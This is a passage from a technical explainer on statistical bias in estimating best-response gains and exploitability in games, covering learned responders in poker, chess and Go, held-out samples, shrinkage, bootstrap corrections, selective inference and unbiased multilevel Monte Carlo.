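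In a second experiment, van Hasselt chose the degree of a polynomial to fit noisy data. The bias was 0.018 for the in-sample maximum and −0.190 for leave-one-out cross-validation. No estimator is unbiased for every set of true utilities, even with two options and normal errors, because the expectation of any reasonable estimator changes smoothly with them, whereas the slope of the highest true utility changes abruptly where the options tie.

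For an equilibrium check, the direction of the error can matter more than its size. An analyst who wants to show that a player could gain by deviating needs an estimate that doesn't exaggerate the gain, even if it is less accurate overall.

### Learned best responses in large games

Poker, chess and Go have too many strategies for a program to list them all and take the one with the highest average. Researchers instead freeze the policy under test, which turns the game into a single-player learning problem, and use reinforcement learning to train an opponent to beat it. The trained opponent is a fixed strategy, so its average reward over new games is a held-out estimate and, apart from random error, a lower bound on what a best response would earn.

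Timbers and colleagues developed a general method of this kind in *Approximate exploitability*. Their responder combines a tree search with a neural network, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does. Before each move, it samples the opponent's possible hidden cards, using the frozen policy to work out which are likely given the play so far, and searches ahead. It never sees the actual cards. If it could, it would earn more than a best response, and the bound would fail for the same reason that a bidder who sees its rival's bid appears to gain 1/8 in the auction.

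In Leduc poker, a game small enough to solve exactly, a player who acts at random has a NashConv of 4.74. The responder found 4.07 of this, or 86 per cent, with a neural network, and 4.72 with a simple table of values instead. The responder took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as the exact calculation, but the method is meant for games where the exact calculation is impossible.

Timbers and colleagues also tested it on a version of no-limit Texas hold'em with a reduced set of bets, against three crude strategies whose exact NashConv is known. They compared it with local best response, an earlier poker method that looks only a short way ahead and assumes the opponent will call every later bet. The figures are in big blinds per game, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.

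| Frozen strategy | Exact NashConv | Learned response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method missed about a third of the available gain against one of the strategies. The learned response did worst against a player who always calls, and the assumption behind local best response is exactly right for that player.

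The shortfall can be total. In chess, the responder learned to beat an AlphaZero-style agent that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not the same agent after 100,000 steps or more. Timbers and colleagues think that their responder never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The agent was not especially strong, since even after full training it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. In Go, the responder learned to win by steering the game towards final positions that the agent scored wrongly.

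#### Recent results

Positive results from this method are easy to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training a responder with PPO against several frozen policies in a two-player game. The responder won more than half its games against each policy, so none of them was close to an equilibrium. Against a policy called IPPO, it won 96 per cent of games from one side and 91 per cent from the other.

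Low results are harder to interpret. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), responders trained against successive versions of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Their average reward fell to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced versions. We can't tell from the reward alone whether Solly became harder to exploit or the responders became worse at finding its weaknesses.

In a symmetric game, a player can always break even on average by copying the opponent's strategy, so a true best response cannot lose, and a negative exploitability estimate must mean that the search for one failed. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, report negative exploitability for some strategies in Blotto, a game of dividing troops among battlefields, and explain that their PPO responder gives only a lower bound. Poker is also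 symmetric when players alternate seats, yet local best response scored −1,622.7 ± 158.9 against their agent in full no-limit hold'em. If that score is in thousandths of a big blind per hand, like the match results reported beside it, the supposed best response lost more than twice the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand. The score therefore gives no evidence that the agent is close to equilibrium. The evidence for the agent's strength comes from 900,000 hands against the poker program Slumbot, in which it roughly broke even.

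Pieroth and Sandholm note that the method of Timbers and colleagues gives a lower bound on the utility loss, and that a lower bound does not verify an approximate equilibrium. If the bound is 0.01, the true loss could be 0.01, but it could also be 1.

### Choosing again on the held-out sample

Held-out evaluation works only if sample B plays no part in the choice. Suppose an analyst is disappointed by the held-out gain, searches for another deviation and tests it on B, repeating this until ten deviations have been tested, then reports the largest gain. B has become a selection sample. If the ten deviations are equally good and their errors on B are independent with standard deviation s, the reported gain is 1.54s too high on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes the same habit among data scientists, who often use one round of cross-validation both to pick a model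 and to report its accuracy.

*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) is a mild example. To test an agent in games too large to solve, Holeček and Lisý train ten PPO responders for each seat, play each responder for 100,000 games, and take the highest of the ten averages. They call the sum over both seats a lower bound on NashConv for a given search budget, and warn that it is comparable only with results at the same budget. The highest of the ten averages is an in-sample maximum, so it can exceed the true expected payoff of even the best of the ten responders. The excess is tiny with this many games. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the errors are independent and normal, it is at most about 0.005 per seat, while the smallest average in their results is 0.168. The weakness of the search is a much larger concern, and training ten responders instead of one reduces that weakness.

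Replacing negative held-out gains with zero is also a choice made on sample B, and it can bias the average upward even though a true utility loss is never negative. If the chosen deviation is worth exactly as much as the current strategy, the positive errors remain and the negative ones become zero, which leaves an average gain of 0.40s. An analyst who combines results from many signals or runs should average the raw figures, including the negative ones.

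If the search has to continue after the analyst has looked at B, the analyst can draw a third sample and use it once, to evaluate the final deviation. If that would take too much computation, the analyst can correct for reusing B by setting a stricter confidence level. For example, if ten deviations are fixed before anyone looks at B, testing each at the 99.5 per cent level keeps the chance of any false gain below 5 per cent. This correction is not enough if each new deviation depends on earlier results from B. The analyst then needs either fresh simulations or a bound that holds for every strategy the search could have produced.

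## Shrinkage and other corrections to the estimate

Held-out evaluation replaces the winning estimate with a new one from fresh simulations. An analyst can instead keep the original simulations and correct the estimate.

### Combining each estimate with a prior

Smith and Winkler treat an estimate as noisy evidence about an option's true value. Before any simulation, the analyst states a prior probability distribution for the true values. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the estimates to give a posterior distribution. The analyst then chooses the option with the highest posterior mean and reports that mean as its value.

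Suppose that the prior for every option is normal with mean m and standard deviation ω, and that the estimate Xₖ has an independent normal error with standard deviation sₖ. The posterior mean of option k is

αₖXₖ + (1 − αₖ)m, where αₖ = ω²/(ω² + sₖ²).

An estimate without noise has a weight α of 1 and stays as it is, while a very noisy one moves almost all the way to m. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It can change the order of the estimates, but only if some are more precise than others.

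In the next table, a bidder with value 0.8 tests four bids in the running auction, each against a separate set of 100 simulated opponents. The prior's mean of 0.29 and standard deviation of 0.03 match those of the four true utilities, which a real analyst would not know.

| Bid | True utility | Wins | Estimate | Standard error | Weight α | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 41 | 0.246 | 0.029 | 0.51 | 0.268 |
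| 0.30 | 0.30 | 67 | 0.335 | 0.024 | 0.60 | 0.317 |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 83 | 0.332 | 0.016 | 0.78 | 0.323 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 100 | 0.300 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.300 |

The bid of 0.30 has the highest raw estimate, but that estimate is noisier than the one for 0.40, so it shrinks more. After shrinkage, the program chooses 0.40, which has the highest true utility, and reports an estimated utility of 0.323 instead of 0.335.

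### Why the selected posterior mean is right on average

Once the estimates are known, the chosen option c is fixed, and its expected true value given those estimates is its posterior mean by definition. The posterior mean's expected error is therefore zero for every possible set of estimates, however the analyst chose c. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives this proof and adds that shrinkage also leads to better choices. The average true value of the options that any rule selects equals their average posterior mean, so no rule does better on average than always picking the option with the highest posterior mean.

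This average is over many problems whose true values follow the prior. In a particular game, the reported value can still be too high or too low on average over repeated simulations.

The guarantee also concerns the chosen option, whereas utility loss depends on the best one. Even with the right prior, the selected posterior mean falls short of the best utility by the expected regret. To estimate the best utility, a Bayesian would report the posterior mean of the maximum, E[max μₖ | X], which is at least as high as the highest posterior mean. This estimate also requires a good prior. *Estimation of the Larger of the Two Normal Means* (1968) compares five estimators, including the posterior mean of the maximum under a flat prior. For two tied options, that estimator is too high by 0.56τ on average, compared with 0.40τ for the uncorrected maximum, where τ is the standard deviation of the noise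 in the difference between the two estimates.

### A wrong prior

Suppose that ten options have true values with standard deviation s, and that the error in each estimate also has standard deviation s. The correct weight is then 1/2. If the analyst uses the right prior mean but the wrong spread, the average errors are as follows.

| Standard deviation of the analyst's prior | Weight α | Error in the chosen option's reported value |
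|---|---|---|
| 0.5s | 0.2 | −0.65s |
| s (correct) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2s | 0.8 | +0.65s |
| Infinite (flat prior) | 1.0 | +1.09s |

An error in the prior mean also carries over, multiplied by 1 − α.

A flat prior leaves every estimate unchanged, so it corrects no bias. This is consistent with the proof that the selected posterior mean is unbiased, because the proof requires the true values to follow the prior. True values spread as widely as a flat prior implies would almost never be close enough for noise to change their order. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, people's priors are usually flatter than the true distribution, so some upward bias tends to remain.

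Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of Smith and Winkler's remedy, questioned where the prior should come from. This is a difficulty in a search for a best response, where bids near the best one differ very little in utility and so need a very narrow prior. The simple formula also does not account for the similarity between neighbouring bids' utilities.

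### Estimating the prior from the options

A hierarchical model treats the prior's mean and spread as unknown and infers them from the estimates. In the version that Berman and colleagues test, the prior mean m is the average of the estimates, and the prior variance ω² is the variance of the estimates minus the variance expected from noise, or zero if that difference is negative.

One of the readers' comments provides a good test case, in which nine boxes have noisy labels and a tenth has an exact label of 50. Each noisy label is the number of coins in the box plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The noisy labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Their variance is 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, which leaves 5 for real differences between the boxes. The weight is therefore 5/71.5, or 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4. This makes the box with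 the exact label the better choice, and all nine noisy boxes did hold only 45 coins.

Berman and colleagues point out that the estimated spread is noisy when there are few options. With two equally precise estimates, the formula sets ω to zero whenever they differ by less than τ, and both shrink to their average. Shrinkage can also make the estimated value too low when one option really is far better than the rest.

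In a game with many signal cells, the cells can supply the missing information. Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse*, the July 2026 blog post on decision trees, that his 2007 paper with Rogard and Lu offered hierarchical Bayesian inference and a bootstrap as remedies. He notes that his problem involved many separate choices between two options, whereas Smith and Winkler's involved a single choice among many options of unequal precision.

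Suppose each cell has two actions and the true gaps between them vary across cells with mean zero and standard deviation ω. The estimated gaps have variance ω² + τ², so subtracting τ² gives ω². If the gaps are normal, the better action beats the average of the two by 0.40ω on average, while the in-sample maxima give 0.40√(ω² + τ²). When ω = τ, the in-sample figure is 41 per cent too high. A single cell provides little information about ω, but with hundreds of cells a hierarchical model can estimate it well and remove most of this excess.

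### No unbiased estimator from a fixed sample

Suppose a bidder with value 0.8 compares a bid of 0.50, which always earns 0.30, with a bid of 0.40, which earns 0.40 with unknown probability p. The best expected utility is the larger of 0.30 and 0.40p. As a function of p, it is flat up to a kink at p = 0.75, where the two bids tie, and then rises.

After N simulated plays, the program has seen some number j of wins. An estimator assigns a value δⱼ to each possible j, and its expectation is

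Σ δⱼ × (N choose j) × pʲ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ.

This is a polynomial in p, so it has no kinks, and therefore no choice of the values δⱼ can make it equal the best utility for every p.

The same obstacle arises with normal errors, where the expectation of any estimator is also smooth. *Estimation of the Larger Translation Parameter* (Blumenthal and Cohen, 1968) leaves unbiased estimation to a later paper. Van Hasselt credits Blumenthal and Cohen with proving that same year that no unbiased estimator exists for the larger of two normal means. Dhariyal and co-authors extended the result in 1985 to any number of options and to many other distributions.

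Subtracting the bias doesn't avoid the problem, because the bias depends on the true gap between the options, which the analyst can only estimate from the same noisy data.

### Jackknife and bootstrap corrections

The comparison between a full sample and its two halves can also serve as a correction. Let M be the full-sample maximum and H the average of the two half-sample maxima. If the bias is proportional to 1/N, the remaining bias is about H − M, so a half-sample jackknife reports

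M − (H − M) = 2M − H.

When options tie, the bias falls only as 1/√N, and this correction removes just 41 per cent of it.

A bootstrap correction resamples the simulated plays many times and recomputes the highest average each time. The program estimates the bias as the mean excess of these maxima over M, the original highest average, and subtracts it from M. A parametric bootstrap draws from a fitted distribution instead of resampling the plays. With normal errors and known variances, it gives the same result on average as the half-sample jackknife, because both methods double the variance of the estimates. The bootstrap does so by adding as much noise as the estimates already contain, and the jackknife by halving the sample.

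The table shows the average error, relative to the best true utility, for two options with equally precise estimates and independent normal errors.

| True gap | No correction | Shrinkage with an estimated prior | Bootstrap or half-sample jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40τ | +0.13τ | +0.23τ |
| τ | +0.08τ | −0.20τ | −0.03τ |
| 2τ | +0.01τ | −0.25τ | −0.03τ |

Shrinkage does best at a tie and worst elsewhere. At a gap of 2τ, both corrections are worse than doing nothing.

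The corrections also make the estimate more variable. At a tie, the parametric bootstrap raises its variance by 23 per cent and the half-sample jackknife by 37 per cent. The mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, falls by about 6 per cent with the bootstrap and rises by about 5 per cent with the jackknife.

Berman and colleagues explain that the ordinary bootstrap doesn't become accurate when the options' true values are tied, even in very large samples. Some modified versions draw smaller samples, and others first test whether the options are tied and treat them as equal if so. Each version has a setting that the analyst must choose, and drawing very small samples made the correction too strong in their simulations. The simulations compared two treatments, with 20 to 100 people in total. For estimating the best true value, two-fold cross-validation had the least bias at a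 tie, and the bootstrap did best when the treatments differed by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of a single person's outcome. At 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected maximum was best.

### Confidence intervals for a selected winner

The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is valid for an option fixed in advance. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that the interval no longer has 95 per cent coverage when the data determine which option it describes. With independent normal errors, the winner's interval contains its true value 78 per cent of the time when ten options are tied and 8 per cent of the time when a hundred are.

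*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) corrects for the upward bias by conditioning on which option won. The winner's estimate must be above the runner-up's, so if the errors are independent, its distribution is a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's estimate. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the observed estimate would be the median of this cut-off curve. It is median-unbiased, meaning it is equally likely to be too high or too low. Using other percentiles in place of the median gives a confidence interval.

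A winner that leads by three standard errors needs almost no correction. If it leads by one, its estimate moves down by about 0.3 standard errors. When the top two options are nearly tied, the correction can be much too large. In the auction table, the bid of 0.30 won with an estimated utility of 0.335 against 0.332, a lead of about an eighth of its standard error. The median-unbiased estimate is 0.20, far below the true utility of 0.30. In such cases the confidence interval can even be infinitely long.

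Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid method, which keeps the result within a wider interval designed to cover all the options at once. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that the hybrid's coverage guarantee holds on average over possible winners, but no longer for each winner separately. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the hybrid intervals were wider than necessary.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that some methods require independent estimates, which would rule out common random numbers. Those methods' intervals also stay wide when the winner is obvious. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, get shorter intervals by adding some randomness to the selection. This can make the choice slightly worse, although they report that selection quality stays close to that of picking the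 top options.

When the method is applied to gains over the current strategy, the interval's lower limit is also a lower limit on the utility loss, because the best deviation gains at least as much as the chosen one. The upper limit covers only the chosen deviation, and another may gain more, so it cannot show that a profile is an approximate equilibrium.

### Removing the bias with a random sample size

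*Unbiased Monte Carlo for Optimization and Functions of Expectations via Multi-Level Randomization* (Blanchet and Glynn, 2015) removes the bias entirely. Its method starts from the highest payoff in a single simulated play and adds the changes from repeatedly doubling the sample. In the running auction, the estimated ex ante utility of a best response averages 7/24 with one opponent per value and 6/24 with two. The first doubling therefore contributes −1/24 and all later doublings together −2/24, bringing the total to the true 4/24.

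A program can't carry out infinitely many doublings, so it picks one at random:

1. Simulate one play and record the highest payoff that any option would have earned.
2. Draw a whole number L, which equals n with probability p(n), for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
3. Simulate 2ᴸ⁺¹ new plays and compute D, the full-sample maximum minus the average of the two half-sample maxima.
4. Add D/p(L) to the payoff from step 1.

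The program draws doubling number n with probability p(n) and multiplies its change by 1/p(n), so on average each doubling contributes exactly its own change. The program repeats the four steps many times and averages the results. Blanchet and Glynn recommend probabilities that fall by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, from one level to the next. A run then needs about 5.4 simulated plays on average.

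The impossibility result assumes a fixed sample size N, so this does not contradict it. With N fixed, the expectation of an estimator is a polynomial of degree at most N. When the sample size has no upper limit, the expectation is an infinite sum of polynomials, which can have a kink. If a program caps the sample size to save time, the estimate again has the bias of the largest sample allowed.

#### The cost in variance

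Rare runs with very large samples get very large weights, because the estimator divides the change at each level by that level's probability. For a bidder with value 0.8 who can choose any bid, the change at level n = 10 averages about −0.001. The recommended probability of that level is about 1 in 51,000, so such a run typically adds about −50 to the estimate, although the true utility is 0.32.

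The probabilities p(n) must fall faster than 1/2ⁿ to keep the expected number of plays finite, but slowly enough to keep the variance finite. When two options tie exactly, the average of D² falls only as 1/2ⁿ, so no choice of probabilities meets both requirements. Blanchet and Glynn assume a single best option for this calculation. Blanchet, Glynn and Pei (2019), in *Unbiased Multilevel Monte Carlo*, similarly require a function that is smooth near the true means, and the maximum is not smooth at a tie.

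Continuous bids in the running auction are an intermediate case. The bias at a given value falls as N^(−2/3), so D² falls roughly as 2^(−4n/3). The recommended probabilities fall faster than that, which makes the variance infinite. Probabilities proportional to 2^(−7n/6) would keep both the variance and the expected amount of computation finite.

Blanchet and colleagues reduced the variance by starting from a larger sample. They fitted a regression to Beijing air-pollution data, using random samples of at least about a thousand observations, and averaged 10,000 runs. Their unbiased estimate of the lowest achievable error at first fluctuated more than the estimate from ordinary fixed-size samples, but it ended close to the correct value, while the fixed-size estimate stayed biased.

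#### Averaging over signals

Ties do less harm when they occur only at isolated signals. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Giles and Goda (2017) study how to value information about one uncertain input, a problem from health economics. They draw a value of that input, compare treatments on samples of increasing size, and use the same difference between full-sample and half-sample maxima. If one treatment has the highest average in the full sample and in both halves, the difference is exactly zero.

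The difference therefore matters mainly when the input is close to a point where the best treatment changes. With 2ⁿ plays, the chance of being that close is of order 2^(−n/2), and D² is then of order 2⁻ⁿ. The overall average of D² is therefore of order 2^(−3n/2), which falls fast enough to allow finite variance with a finite expected number of plays.

The running auction with a finite grid of bids meets their main conditions. For example, bids of 0.40 and 0.45 give equal utility only when the bidder's value is 0.85, and the gap between their utilities grows in proportion to the value's distance from 0.85.

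Giles and Goda's estimator has a small bias because it stops at a fixed largest sample, but they note that choosing the level at random would remove it. Halving the error takes about four times as much computation, compared with eight to sixteen times for the standard two-loop calculation. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (Goda, 2016) had already presented two unbiased estimators for the same problem.

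*Unbiased Optimal Stopping via the MUSE* (2021) extends the approach to decisions over several stages, with finite variance and finite expected computation time under weaker smoothness conditions. *Unbiased Multilevel Monte Carlo methods for intractable distributions* (2022) covers cases where a program can't sample directly from the distribution it needs. This could help when players' signals are related and it is hard to sample the opponents' signals given the player's own.

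### Use in equilibrium checks

Game theorists use the bootstrap on estimated gains, but Wiedenbeck and co-authors use it to set a confidence level for the gain and do not subtract the bias. Shrinkage, intervals for selected winners and randomised multilevel estimators come from decision analysis, statistics and simulation research. Published work seems rarely, if ever, to apply them to best-response gains.

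Researchers who measure exploitability have mostly dealt with this bias in other ways. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes best responses exactly by linear programming, so its measurements contain no sampling error. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) estimates exploitability from recorded play and selects the strategies with the lowest estimate. It bounds their true exploitability by four times the largest error in any estimated difference between strategy profiles, but this uniform bound does not correct the estimate. *Approximate exploitability* uses a trained responder in games too large for exact calculation.

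A player's signal corresponds to the uncertain input in the health economists' problem. A verifier for a single-stage auction could therefore use a randomised version of Giles and Goda's estimator if it can draw many sets of opponents for the same signal. This would remove the maximisation bias but not the discretisation error.
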